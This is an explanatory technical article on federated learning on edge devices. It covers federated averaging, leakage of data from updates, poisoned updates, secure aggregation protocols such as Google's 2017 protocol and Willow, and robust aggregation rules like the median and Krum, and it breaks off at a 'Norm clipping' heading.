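# Federated learning on edge devices with secure aggregation and detection of poisoned updates

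## How edge devices train a shared model, and what can go wrong

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on raw data that stays on the many phones, sensors or vehicles that recorded it. Engineers call these machines edge devices because they sit at the edge of the network. A central server sends out the current model, each device improves its copy using its own data, and the server combines the results into the next version.

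McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google coined the term "federated learning" in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phones in mind. Everything people type on their phones would help train a better keyboard, but it includes passwords and private messages. Google later used the method to train next-word prediction for its Gboard keyboard, and *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) also describes production systems at Apple and Meta. A few hospitals or banks can use the same method, but phones and sensors are harder because there are so many of them and no one vouches for each device.

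### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) breaks each round into five steps. First, the server selects some of the devices that currently qualify; a phone might qualify only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. The selected devices then download a training program and the model's current weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Next, each device runs gradient descent on its own data. It computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the model's error fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. The server then collects and averages the devices' updates. Finally, it applies the average to the shared model. A typical job on phones involves 50 to 5,000 devices per round and 500 to 10,000 rounds,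 and takes between one and ten days.

McMahan and colleagues named their version of this procedure federated averaging. Suppose K devices take part in a round, device k holds nₖ training examples, and n is the total across all K. Device k starts from the shared weights w and finishes its local training with weights wₖ. The server then sets

new w = (n₁/n)·w₁ + (n₂/n)·w₂ + … + (n_K/n)·w_K

so a device with twice as many examples counts twice as much. The fractions add up to one, which means the server can equally well average the differences wₖ − w and add the result to w. Nothing in the formula checks nₖ.

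A device could also upload its gradient and let the server take the step. If every device takes exactly one step on all its data, both methods give the same result. If gₖ is device k's gradient and η is the step size, then wₖ = w − η·gₖ, and averaging the weights gives w minus η times the average gradient, which is what the server would have computed from the gradients. The methods differ once a device takes a second step, because each later gradient is computed at the weights the previous step produced, and the upload reflects only the total change in weights. In this field, "update" can mean either a gradient or such a difference in weights.

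Devices need to communicate much less when they take several local steps per round. On a standard handwritten-digit recognition task, McMahan and colleagues needed 626 rounds to reach 99% accuracy when each device sent one gradient per round, but only 20 when each device made five passes over its data in batches of ten. On next-word prediction, using posts from over 500,000 social-network users as a substitute for phone data, the number of rounds needed to reach a fixed accuracy fell from 820 to 35. The same experiments showed that averaging the weights of two networks that start from different random weights produces a bad model. Starting every device from the same w each round avoids this, at least for moderate amounts of local training.

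### Slow connections and uneven data

Edge devices are slower than machines in a data centre, more spread out and not always on. Avent and colleagues estimate that a typical application has between a million and ten billion devices, and expect 5% or more of those that start a round to drop out, for instance because the owner unplugs the phone. Most devices take part in a given training job only once, so the server cannot build a record of each one's behaviour. McMahan and colleagues assumed an upload speed of 1 megabyte per second or less. Their next-word model had about five million weights, or about 20 megabytes at four bytes each, so uploading it would take at least 20 seconds per round. Daly and colleagues reported that by 2024 the memory and processing power of phones had become the main obstacle to training large models, and that production systems could reliably handle only models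 with millions of weights, several orders of magnitude fewer than a large language model has.

Data differs from device to device in both kind and amount. Papers call such data non-IID ("not independent and identically distributed"), or uneven in plainer terms. Uneven data causes problems because each device trains towards its own optimum. For example, suppose a model has a single weight w, and two devices have equally many examples. The first device's error is w², which is smallest at w = 0. The second's is 9(w − 10)², which is smallest at w = 10. The combined error is smallest at w = 9, because the second device's error rises more steeply. Gradient averaging with small enough steps converges to 9. If both devices instead train to completion before uploading, the server averages 0 and 10 to get 5, and further rounds give the same result.

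The effect of uneven data varies. In the digit experiment, training took 229 rounds instead of 20 when McMahan and colleagues gave most devices examples of only two digits. With some settings, local training did worse than sending plain gradients. But in a text experiment that treated each speaking role in Shakespeare as a device, training took 41 rounds on the uneven data and 192 on an evenly shuffled version. The researchers guessed that a few roles with a lot of text made local training especially useful.

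In *Structural impact of non-IID heterogeneity on federated behavioral anomaly detection*, Robalino-Díaz, Cabrera-Andrade and colleagues (2026) report a more worrying case. They trained a detector of abnormal behaviour in connected industrial sensors and medical devices, first on pooled data and then by federated averaging across ten simulated devices. The model was a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. The centrally trained model had a recall of 0.993, meaning it caught 99.3% of the real anomalies, and missed 101. With federated training, recall fell to 0.530 and missed anomalies rose to 7,246. Most of the loss was on the two medical devices, where about 95% of the test records were anomalies and recall dropped to 0.290. The industrial sensors, which had a more balanced mix of normal and abnormal records, kept a recall of 0.917. Recall was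 also unstable during federated training, staying above 0.99 for the first four rounds but standing at 0.373 in the nineteenth.

The headline figure overstates how much the federated model had lost. Overall, it ranked abnormal records above normal ones as well as before (an AUC, the usual measure of ranking, of 0.995 for both models). But the scale of its scores had changed, so many anomalies now fell below the fixed cut-off of 0.5. When the researchers recalibrated the scores without retraining the model, overall recall returned to 0.999. Recall on the medical devices rose to 0.990, but I would not call the recalibrated detector usable there, because the study's balanced accuracy of 0.607 implies that it raised a false alarm on more than three quarters of the normal medical records. The study also had no federated run on evenly shuffled data, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effect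 of uneven data from that of federated training itself. However, the damage was concentrated in the two devices with the most lopsided data, which points to unevenness.

### What an update gives away

The update a device uploads can reveal its data even if the raw data never leaves the device. In a footnote, McMahan and colleagues describe a simple text model with one weight per word. The gradient is non-zero only for words that appear in the data, so the upload reveals which words the person typed.

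Neural network updates can leak training data in a less obvious way. Suppose the first layer is fully connected, so that every neuron receives the whole input x, and only one example has activated a certain neuron. The gradient for that neuron's weights is then some number c times x, and the gradient for its bias, the constant it adds, is c. Anyone who holds the upload can recover x exactly by dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient. For example, an input of (0.2, 0.7) with c = 3 produces the gradients (0.6, 2.1) and 3, and dividing the first by the second gives (0.2, 0.7).

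When a device trains on a batch of examples, several usually activate the same neuron and their contributions mix. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) get around much of this problem by recovering any example that has a neuron to itself, subtracting its contribution from all the other neurons, and repeating the process with neurons that now have only one example left. They recovered 94–100% of the images in batches of up to 128 from ImageNet, a standard photo collection, using one upload from an honestly trained network, without any interference by the attacker. But the method needs a fully connected first layer, which most modern image models lack. It also needs the gradient of a single training step, whereas devices using federated averaging usually send the combined result of several.

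Other recent work is more reassuring. In *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared three families of attack and judged gradient matching the most practical. In this attack, the attacker starts from a random image, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the image until that gradient resembles the real one. Gradient matching needs no special access, but it performed poorly on larger batches and higher resolutions, and running several local training steps was itself a defence. Attacks in which the server's operator tampers with the model recovered better images, but they require changes that devices can detect. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) concluded that gradient matching is unlikely to succeed against modern image models, even when the batch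 is a single image, provided the operator follows the protocol.

These results are compatible because they concern different attacks on different networks. Valadi and colleagues excluded attacks that solve for the input directly, partly because they said such attacks typically require tampering, but the 2026 attack requires none. They also excluded data other than images and attackers who have a trained model of what the data looks like. An operator who trains a modern vision model with several local steps therefore has fair grounds for confidence. An operator who trains a small fully connected network on tables of sensor readings or patient records, and collects single-step gradients, has much less. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi also recovered a complete batch of 64 rows of tabular data by observation alone. It is still "poorly understood" when such attacks pose a realistic threat, according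 to *SPEAR++* (2025), which presents another of them.

That uncertainty has already affected a Swedish pilot described by Valadi and colleagues, in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The country's data-protection authority concluded that the uploaded weights might contain sensitive information that an attacker could expose, and the partners did not extend the project. The authority has since become more open to such projects, provided that the people running them assess the risk properly.

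EDPS (2025) also warns organisations against assuming that updates are anonymous. Staff at the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, wrote this technical briefing with the Spanish data-protection agency, and it does not state an official policy position. An update counts as personal data if someone could extract information about an individual from it, and the organisation responsible has to examine that case by case when it designs the system. The briefing describes reconstructing training data from updates as complicated and likely to work for only a fraction of the data.

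### What a bad update can do

Devices can also endanger the shared model. An attacker who controls a device can upload a poisoned update, one made to damage the model or plant a behaviour in it. Untargeted poisoning aims to lower accuracy across the board. The US standards institute, in NIST (2025), calls this an availability attack and notes that ordinary performance measurements usually reveal it. A backdoor is harder to detect because the model behaves normally except on inputs the attacker chose, often ones that contain a particular trigger. NIST mentions face-recognition systems that researchers poisoned so that sunglasses or earrings caused errors. Testing such a system only on images without the trigger would not reveal the backdoor.

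Faulty sensors and software bugs can produce bad updates, just as attackers can. Computer scientists call a device Byzantine if it may send anything at all, whether through malice or malfunction. A defence against Byzantine devices can therefore work without identifying the cause.

An attacker can corrupt either the data a device trains on or the update it uploads. To corrupt the data, the attacker can mislabel examples or hold a misleading object in front of the camera, then let the device train as usual. This takes no technical control over the device, but it limits the attacker to updates that gradient descent can produce from some set of examples. An attacker who controls the training software can skip training and upload any list of numbers, including every list that false data could have produced. Software checks on the device might stop this kind of tampering, but they would not stop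 someone from showing the camera a misleading object.

In a simple example, a model has two weights, and five devices with the same number of training examples each send their proposed changes to those weights.

| Device | Update |
|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 0.9) |
| 2 | (1.1, 1.0) |
| 3 | (0.9, 1.1) |
| 4 | (1.0, 1.0) |
| 5 | (−9, 1) |

The first four updates are honest, and their average is (1, 1). Including the fifth changes the average to (−1, 1), so the first weight moves in the wrong direction. For five updates to average (−1, 1), they must add up to (−5, 5). The honest updates add up to (4, 4), so the attacker sends the difference, (−9, 1). Under a plain average, one device that can estimate what the others will send can set the result to any value. In a larger group, it has to send a larger update. To produce the same average among a thousand devices, the first number would have to be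 about −1,999. This example doesn't show how much damage poisoned updates do at realistic scale.

Device 5 is easy to spot in the table. A server that can read the updates could discard that device's update, or replace the average with a rule that limits the influence of outliers. Either choice takes some judgement, because an honest device with unusual data, like the medical devices in the sensor study, may also send an update unlike the rest.

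But a server that can read device 5's update can also read the other four, which may reveal what their owners typed or what their monitors recorded. Secure aggregation addresses this problem, and Google developed a protocol for it that adds up updates the server cannot read. The EDPS assessment recommends both this kind of cryptography to protect confidentiality and the analysis of individual updates for statistical anomalies to catch poisoning. In the example, however, secure aggregation would show the server only the total, (−5, 5). Five honest devices that each sent (−1, 1) would have produced the same total, so the server could not detect the poisoning from it.

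## Google's protocol for adding up updates that the server cannot read

A server that runs federated averaging needs only the weighted sum of the updates and the total number of training examples. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes a protocol that computes such sums without revealing the individual updates to the server.

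The team, almost all at Google, designed the protocol for phones, which ruled out much of the existing cryptography. Phones can contact one another only through the server, and they disconnect without warning. An update may hold millions of numbers, so the team wanted a phone to send at most twice as much data as it would without protection.

### Masks that cancel

Each pair of devices agrees on a random number, called a mask. One device adds the mask to its input and the other subtracts it, so the mask cancels out when the server adds the two uploads. All arithmetic is modulo some number R, so results wrap around to 0 when they reach R. An input plus a random mask is then equally likely to be any number from 0 to R − 1, so on its own it reveals nothing about the input.

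For example, suppose R is 100 and devices 1, 2 and 3 hold the inputs 10, 11 and 9. Devices 1 and 2 share the mask 37, devices 1 and 3 share 52, and devices 2 and 3 share 68. In each pair, the lower-numbered device adds the mask and the other subtracts it.

| Device | Input | Masks | Upload (modulo 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | + 37 + 52 | 99 |
| 2 | 11 | − 37 + 68 | 42 |
| 3 | 9 | − 52 − 68 | 89 |

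The uploads add up to 230, which is 30 modulo 100, and 10 + 11 + 9 is also 30. A real update is a long list of numbers, which the device rounds to whole numbers and masks separately. The modulus R has to be large enough that the true sum never wraps around.

Bonawitz and colleagues had each pair of devices agree on a short seed instead of exchanging a full mask. Both devices feed the seed into a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches it into a long list of random-looking numbers and always produces the same list from the same seed. If devices exchanged the masks themselves, a phone in a group of 1,000 would have to handle 999 lists, each as long as the model.

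The devices agree on seeds by Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a standard method from the 1970s. Device u picks a secret number a and publishes gᵃ, where g is a public constant in a suitable number system. Device v picks b and publishes gᵇ. Each device then raises the other's public value to the power of its own secret number, and both get gᵃᵇ. The server relays the public values but cannot feasibly compute gᵃᵇ from them. A device needs only one secret number to share a different seed with every other device.

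### Repairing the sum after a dropout

Suppose device 3 loses its connection after the devices agree on their masks but before it uploads anything. The server holds 99 and 42, which add up to 41 modulo 100, but the correct sum of the two remaining inputs is 21. The error of 20 comes from device 3's masks, because 52 + 68 is 120, or 20 modulo 100.

Before it uploads, every device splits its secret key among the others in case it drops out. The server could instead ask devices 1 and 2 for the seeds they share with device 3, but another device might drop out while answering, and the server would have to start another repair, possibly many times over.

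The protocol uses Shamir's secret sharing, which encodes a secret as a point on a random curve. For example, to let any two devices recover the number 5, a device draws a line through 5 at x = 0 with a random slope, say 3. It then hands out the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14, as shares. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the 5. A single share is compatible with every possible secret, provided the arithmetic is modulo a prime number. If recovery should take t shares, the device uses a random polynomial of degree t − 1 instead of a line.

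In the example, devices 1 and 2 each send the server their share of device 3's secret key. The server rebuilds the key, combines it with the public keys of devices 1 and 2 to get the two seeds, and regenerates the masks 52 and 68. Subtracting them from 41 leaves 21.

### A private mask for late uploads

This repair can expose device 3's input if the device was only slow. Its upload of 89 may arrive after the server has rebuilt the device's masks, and the server can then compute 89 + 52 + 68 = 209, or 9 modulo 100, which is device 3's input. A dishonest server could get the same result deliberately by falsely announcing that a device had dropped out.

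Bonawitz and colleagues therefore had each device add a private mask that it shares with nobody. Device u generates it from its own seed, bᵤ, and splits that seed among the other devices as well. If xᵤ is the device's input, PRG is the pseudorandom generator and sᵤᵥ is the seed that devices u and v have in common, the masked upload is

yᵤ = xᵤ + PRG(bᵤ) + Σ PRG(sᵤᵥ) over all v > u − Σ PRG(sᵤᵥ) over all v < u (mod R)

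If a device's upload arrived in time, the server now asks the other devices for their shares of that device's private seed. Otherwise, it asks for their shares of the secret key behind that device's pairwise masks. An honest device never hands over both kinds of share for the same device.

If the private masks in the example are 25, 60 and 14, the three uploads become 24, 2 and 3. If device 3 drops out, the server adds 24 and 2 to get 26, then subtracts the private masks 25 and 60 and the leftover 20. The result is −79, or 21 modulo 100, as before. If device 3's upload then arrives late, the server can remove the pairwise masks, but this leaves 23, which is the input 9 plus the private mask 14, which the server cannot rebuild.

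The whole protocol takes four exchanges between the server and the devices:

1. Each device sends its public keys, and the server passes the full list to everyone.
2. Each device splits its secret key and its private seed into shares, encrypts every share for its recipient and sends them through the server.
3. Each device uploads its masked update.
4. The server announces whose uploads arrived. The remaining devices send the shares it needs, and it removes the masks.

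At least t devices have to stay until the end, or the server cannot compute the sum. Bonawitz and colleagues proved that a server that follows these steps learns only the sum, even if it pools everything it sees with fewer than t of the devices.

### What the protocol costs

The protocol met its target for communication. With 1,024 devices and updates of about a million 16-bit numbers, each device sends and receives 1.73 times as much data as an unprotected upload would take, or about 3.6 megabytes instead of 2.1. Most of the increase comes from making the entries longer. A sum of 1,024 16-bit numbers can need 26 bits, so every masked entry has to be 26 bits long, which alone increases the data by a factor of 1.63. With 16,384 devices, the total factor rises to 3.62 because each device has to exchange keys and shares with all the others. It falls to 1.98 if the update is also sixteen times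 longer, since keys and shares do not grow with the model.

Computing time depends heavily on how many devices drop out. Bonawitz and colleagues measured it on a workstation, using one processor thread and updates of 100,000 entries. A device needed 0.85 seconds in a group of 500 and 1.7 seconds in a group of 1,000. The server's times were as follows.

| Dropouts | 500 devices | 1,000 devices |
|---|---|---|
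| 0% | 2 s | 5 s |
| 10% | 62 s | 181 s |
| 30% | 143 s | 414 s |

If no devices drop out, the server regenerates one private mask per device. For each device that does drop out, it must regenerate the masks that device shared with every remaining device. If 50 of 500 devices drop out, that means 50 × 450, or 22,500 masks, each as long as the model. The measurements assume that devices drop out at the worst moment, after sharing their keys but before uploading, but dropout rates of 5% or more are normal for phones. The work also grows in proportion to the update's length. At the measured rate, a model with five million weights, like the early next-word predictor, would take one thread about two and a half hours per round with 1,000 devices and 10% dropouts.

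A server can spread that work over many processors, but Google also kept the groups small. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), which describes Google's production system, put the practical limit at hundreds of devices per secure sum because the work grows with the square of the number of devices. The system ran a separate secure sum for each group and then added the groups' totals in the ordinary way. The server therefore saw every group's total, and each phone's update was hidden among only hundreds of others, even if thousands of phones took part in the round.

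### Why several exchanges suit phones badly

Processing time on the phone is a minor problem compared with waiting for other phones. In a test across distant data centres with almost no dropouts, a sum over 1,000 devices took 28 seconds, but those machines were all ready at the start, whereas phones become available one at a time. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024), which describes a later Google design, gives the example of suitable devices checking in at ten per second. At that rate, gathering 10,000 takes more than 15 minutes, and some of the earliest may have gone by then. No device can upload before the group is complete, because each one has to know whose masks to add.

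Waiting also affects whose data reaches the model. A phone with a weak connection or an impatient owner is more likely to miss an exchange when there are four than when there is only one. Ma, Woods and colleagues (2023) point out in *Flamingo* that protocols with many steps favour powerful devices on stable connections, so the resulting model is biased towards their data.

### Cheaper repairs and fewer exchanges

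Researchers first worked on reducing the computation required. In 2020, Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues, in *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead*, let each device share masks with a small random set of neighbours instead of the whole group. According to *DisAgg* (2026), this reduces the server's work for n devices from the order of n² to n log n. But repairs still take more work with every dropout.

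*LightSecAgg* (So et al., 2021) removed that dependence. Each device generates a mask and sends encoded pieces of it to the others. After the uploads, every surviving device adds up the pieces it holds from the other survivors and sends the server only that total. From enough of these totals, the server recovers the sum of the survivors' masks in one step, however many devices have left. In training runs with up to 200 devices, this was 8.5 to 12.7 times faster than the 2017 protocol and 2.9 to 4.4 times faster than its 2020 successor. However, devices must exchange pieces of whole masks, which get longer as the model grows, whereas the older protocols shared only short keys and seeds. *LightSecAgg* also assumes that everyone follows the protocol.

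Flamingo removes the repeated setup. The older protocols need fresh keys in every round, because handling a dropout gives the server the missing device's secret key. If the device used the same key in the next round, the server could work out its pairwise masks, obtain its private mask in the normal way and read its update. In Flamingo, each pair of devices keeps one long-term secret and derives a new seed from it for each round. Each device encrypts its seeds and attaches them to its masked update. A small, randomly chosen group of devices, called decryptors, then helps the server recover either the private seed or the pairwise seeds of each device. The other devices can leave after sending one message.

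Ma and colleagues used Flamingo to train a network to recognise handwritten characters in about 40 minutes. The 2020 protocol took roughly three and a half hours to reach the same accuracy. But Flamingo needs a trusted directory of every device's public keys. It also selects each round's participants in advance and expects most of them to be online when their turn comes, which is a difficult requirement for phones to meet.

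### One message per device

Willow, which its designers presented at the CRYPTO conference in 2025, has no masks between pairs of devices, and so a device does not need to know who else is taking part. A committee of decryptors first creates a public key. Its members hold the matching secret key in pieces, so that no single member can decrypt anything. A device then does the following whenever it is ready:

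1. It picks a fresh one-time key and encrypts its update with it.
2. It encrypts the one-time key with the committee's public key.
3. It sends both to the server and leaves.

Both kinds of encryption are additive, meaning that the server can add encrypted values to get an encryption of their sum. The server adds up the encrypted updates and the encrypted keys separately, then asks the committee to decrypt the sum of the keys. With that sum, the server can decrypt the sum of the updates but not any individual update.

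The encryption of the update works roughly like this. If x is the update and k the one-time key, the device computes

c = a·k + t·e + x (mod q)

where a is a public random value, e is a little random noise, and t is a number larger than any sum the updates can reach. (All of these are polynomials or lists of them, except t and q.) Without the noise, anyone who knew or guessed x could solve for k. Adding the encrypted values of all devices gives a·Σk + t·Σe + Σx. The server subtracts a·Σk, which it can compute once it has the summed key, and takes the remainder modulo t. The noise disappears, because it is a multiple of t, and Σx remains. The key is short even when the update is long, so the committee's work does not depend on the size of the model.

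A malicious device that can see the server's traffic could use it to expose a victim's key. It would add up the encrypted keys of all the other devices except the victim and submit the negative of that total as its own encrypted key. When the keys were summed, all but the victim's would cancel, and the committee would unknowingly decrypt the victim's key. Willow therefore requires each device to attach a zero-knowledge proof that it knows the key it has encrypted. The attacker in this example cannot provide one because it does not know the key it submitted.

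Those proofs account for most of the protocol's overhead. For an update of 100,000 entries, a device uploads just under 500 kilobytes and spends up to 1.8 seconds on the proof, which it can prepare before it has an update to send. The server needs about 0.4 seconds of processor time per device, more than a hundred times as much as in Flamingo. Bell-Clark and colleagues consider this manageable because the server can check each device's proof separately and as it arrives. They estimate that processing for a million devices would cost less than 50 US cents at 2024 prices for spare cloud capacity. *OPA* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024) presents another protocol in which each device sends one message per sum.

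In May 2026 Google announced that it was deploying a one-message protocol. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, wrote that the need for devices to stay online through several exchanges had limited wider use of the company's earlier protocols. They do not name the new protocol, but both worked on Willow, and their description matches it: additive encryption, a single upload, and small committees of devices that help unlock the total. The server's part runs in sealed hardware, and the published total includes noise for differential privacy.

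The protocol will serve Android SafetyCore, a system service that provides on-device protection against unwanted content. Google wants to measure, for example, how often its detectors are right across different phones, without seeing the content that set them off. The sums are statistics about models that are already running and are not used to train any model. A few counts per phone are also a much lighter load than an update with millions of entries. Google has used secure aggregation for training too. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) describes its use in Google's keyboard, and Google Research's *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning* describes its use in the Android feature that predicts which text a user wants to select. The SafetyCore announcement does not show that one-message protocols are ready to replace the older ones for training.

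### What a secure sum leaves exposed

Even a perfect protocol gives the server the sum, and the sum contains information about the devices. With the simple text model that has one weight per word, the server would still learn that someone in the group had typed a certain word, but not who. Larger groups hide each person's data better, but not completely. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *FOVA*, cite a 2025 attack in which a dishonest server may reconstruct training data from gradients that a secure protocol has already added together.

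Several sums together can also reveal more than a single sum does. If the server receives the total for devices A, B and C in one round and for A and B in the next, and the updates have barely changed in between, the difference is roughly C's update. Ali and colleagues warn in *Securing Secure Aggregation* that choosing a different subset of devices each round leads to this kind of leak. The same work, also titled *Multi-Round Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning*, reports that random selection exposed individual models after a number of rounds proportional to the number of devices. Phones have some natural protection because most join a given training job only once. A fixed group of a hundred hospitals or roadside sensors, from which the server picks a few each round, lacks this protection.

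Any t devices that conspire with the server could pool their shares and rebuild another device's secrets, so t has to be larger than the number of conspirators. The threshold has to be higher still if the server might lie, because it could tell half of the devices that device 3 had dropped out and the other half that device 3 had uploaded, and so collect both kinds of share. To prevent this, the 2017 protocol has an optional extra exchange in which the devices sign the list of survivors. They release their shares only after seeing t signatures on the same list.

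An honest device signs one list, but a conspirator can sign two contradictory ones. With n devices, c of them conspirators, the server can collect at most n + c signatures, and it needs 2t to get two lists accepted. The protocol is therefore safe if 2t is greater than n + c. For 1,000 devices, t = 501 is enough against a server acting alone. With t = 667, the protocol is safe even if 333 devices conspire with the server, and any sum the server obtains covers at least 334 honest devices. The higher threshold tolerates fewer dropouts, since the server gets no result if more than 333 devices drop out.

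Willow makes this assumption about the committee instead. Any number of ordinary devices may be malicious, but more than half of the decryptors must be honest. The experiments used 100 decryptors. Bell-Clark and colleagues leave open how to choose them, which matters a great deal if the server's operator makes the choice.

All these thresholds are numbers of devices, and a dishonest server may be able to invent devices. *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes a server that places one real phone in a group of fake devices it controls. If every fake uploads zeros, the secure sum is the victim's update. Bonawitz and colleagues guarded against this by assuming either a trusted registry of device identities or a server that behaves honestly while it distributes the keys. But a registry helps only if whoever runs it keeps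 fake devices out. According to the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, the server could also choose the group to favour real devices that it knows are compromised.

Secure aggregation protects against an intruder or employee who can read the memory of an otherwise honest server, which is the threat Google's 2019 system paper gives as its reason for using it. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) correctly argues that the method cannot withstand a fully malicious server without a trusted third party, but it goes too far in calling the method unnecessary.

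A dishonest server could also send Willow's committee one device's encrypted key in place of the sum. In the version of Willow that allows for such a server, verifiers check every device's proof and confirm that the total includes each device only once. Their combined work grows with the number of devices. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) replaces these checks with a single compact proof. For eight million devices, the proof takes up less than 60 kilobytes and a verifier can check it in under a second. The paper also closes a gap in Willow's security argument by showing that the devices' proofs must meet a stricter standard, so that an attacker cannot use other devices' proofs to construct a false one. Neither method establishes that the devices are real. Bell-Clark and colleagues suggest adding noise to the result to protect against fake devices.

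None of these measures checks whether a device sends its true values. In the example with private masks, device 3 should upload 3. If it uploads 53, the server removes the masks as usual and gets 80 instead of 30. Both uploads look random to the server, so it has no reason to suspect either. Bonawitz and colleagues noted that a server could recognise an absurd total and start again with other devices, but would probably miss a device that had merely doubled its values. They considered having devices prove that their inputs lie in the right range, but found that a single proof would use more resources than the entire protocol. Ma and colleagues exclude malicious updates from Flamingo's scope. Willow does not check for them either, although Bell-Clark and colleagues believe that later techniques for validating hidden inputs would work with its encryption.

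## Aggregation rules that limit the influence of outliers

A server that can read the updates can replace the plain average with a robust aggregation rule, which limits the influence of a minority of bad updates. Most of these rules compare the updates with one another, so they do not work on masked uploads. They need no clean data on the server, unlike defences that score each update against a trusted reference.

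A single device can set a plain average to any value by sending a large enough update. Fixed weights do not prevent this, since a device with half the weight can send an update twice as large. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single bad device can force any result from any weighted sum with fixed, non-zero weights. A robust rule therefore has to take the content of each update into account. The usual choices are still fairly old. *A Comparative Study of Federated Learning Aggregation Strategies* (2026) lists the median, trimmed mean, Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan, all of which date from 2018 or earlier.

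### Medians and trimmed means

The coordinate-wise median handles each of the model's weights separately. If xᵢ[k] is the change that device i proposes to weight k, then

result[k] = median of x₁[k], x₂[k], …, xₙ[k]

In the earlier five-device example, four honest devices sent updates close to (1, 1) and the attacker sent (−9, 1). The proposals for the first weight, in order, are −9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, so their median is 1.0. The median for the second weight is also 1.0, so the rule returns (1, 1), and it would return the same result if the attacker had sent −9 million for the first weight.

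The trimmed mean discards the largest and smallest values for each weight and averages the rest. If the server discards a share β at each end,

result[k] = sum of the remaining values of xᵢ[k] / ((1 − 2β)·n)

Discarding the highest and lowest values leaves 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 for the first weight, so the result is about (0.97, 1). The first number is slightly low because the rule removed a 1.1 from an honest device along with the −9.

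Suppose there are f bad devices and the server discards the f highest and f lowest values. A bad value can remain only if at least f other values are above it and at least f are below it. Only f − 1 of the other values can be bad, so each group includes an honest value, and the bad value must lie between two honest ones.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how accurate a model can be under these rules when every device's data comes from the same source. If each of n devices holds s examples and a share α of the devices is bad, the trimmed mean leaves an error of the order of

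α/√s + 1/√(n·s)

ignoring constants, logarithms and the number of weights. The team proved that no method can do better on strongly convex problems, where the error surface is shaped like a bowl. The median adds a further term of 1/s. With 100 devices, 10,000 examples each and 10% bad devices, both terms in the formula are 0.001. Recruiting 9,900 more devices would reduce the second term to 0.0001 but leave the first unchanged. More devices average out honest noise, but they do not dilute an attacker who controls a fixed share of them.

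### Krum

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates and selects one of them. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to its nearest neighbours:

score(i) = Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖², over the n − f − 2 updates xⱼ closest to xᵢ

The update with the lowest score becomes the result. In the example, n is 5 and the server assumes f = 1, so each score covers two neighbours.

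| Device | Squared distances to its two nearest neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01, 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.01, 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.02, 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 98.02, 100 | 198.02 |

Krum selects device 4's update, (1.0, 1.0). Its designers considered simply adding up each update's distances to all the others, but two colluding devices can defeat that score, because very distant updates affect which one looks most central. Krum instead counts only the nearest n − f − 2 updates, which leaves out f + 1 others. At least one of those must be honest, so the neighbours counted for an honest update, including any poisoned ones, are no further from it than some other honest update is.

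The guarantee requires n to be greater than 2f + 2, which means at least five devices for one bad one. It also requires honest gradients to be accurate. Let g be the true gradient, d the number of weights and σ the typical error per weight in an honest device's gradient, so that the error of the whole gradient is typically √d·σ. Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum's output points, on average, in roughly the direction of g, provided that

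η·√d·σ < ‖g‖, where η² = 2·[n − f + (f·(n − f − 2) + f²·(n − f − 1))/(n − 2f − 2)]

With 20 devices and six bad ones, η is about 14.4, so the error in an honest gradient has to be less than about a fourteenth of the gradient's length. A device can halve its error by using four times as many examples per step. But the condition eventually fails, because gradients shrink as training approaches an optimum and the error does not. The proof therefore guarantees only that training reaches a region where the loss surface is nearly flat.

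Krum computes the distance between every pair of updates, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of devices. A thousand devices form 499,500 pairs, and comparing them for a model with five million weights takes about 2.5 trillion subtractions per round.

The original experiments were small. The team's patent application, *Byzantine Tolerant Gradient Descent For Distributed Machine Learning With Adversaries* (2020), describes 20 simulated workers training a spam filter, each using three emails per step. When a third of the workers sent large random vectors, plain averaging did not converge, but training with Krum proceeded as if there were no attack. In a harder test, 45% of the workers sent a greatly enlarged vector in the opposite direction to the true gradient. After 500 rounds, Krum matched the accuracy of averaging without an attack once honest workers used 20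 examples per step. If this test also had 20 workers, nine were attackers, one more than Krum's proof allows.

Some NIPS reviewers were not convinced by the work, which the conference published as *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017). One pointed out that Krum lagged far behind averaging when nobody attacked. Krum is slow in that case because it discards every device's update but one. The same reviewer pointed out that the spam dataset contained only 4,601 emails, and another noted that 500 rounds is an early stage of training.

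Multi-Krum reduces this waste by averaging the m updates with the lowest scores. In the example, with m = 4, it returns (1, 1), the average of the honest updates. In the spam test, with m set to n − f and a third of the workers bad, it learned as fast as averaging did without an attack. A reviewer objected that this choice of m assumes the server knows how many devices are bad, which it normally does not.

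### Norm clipping

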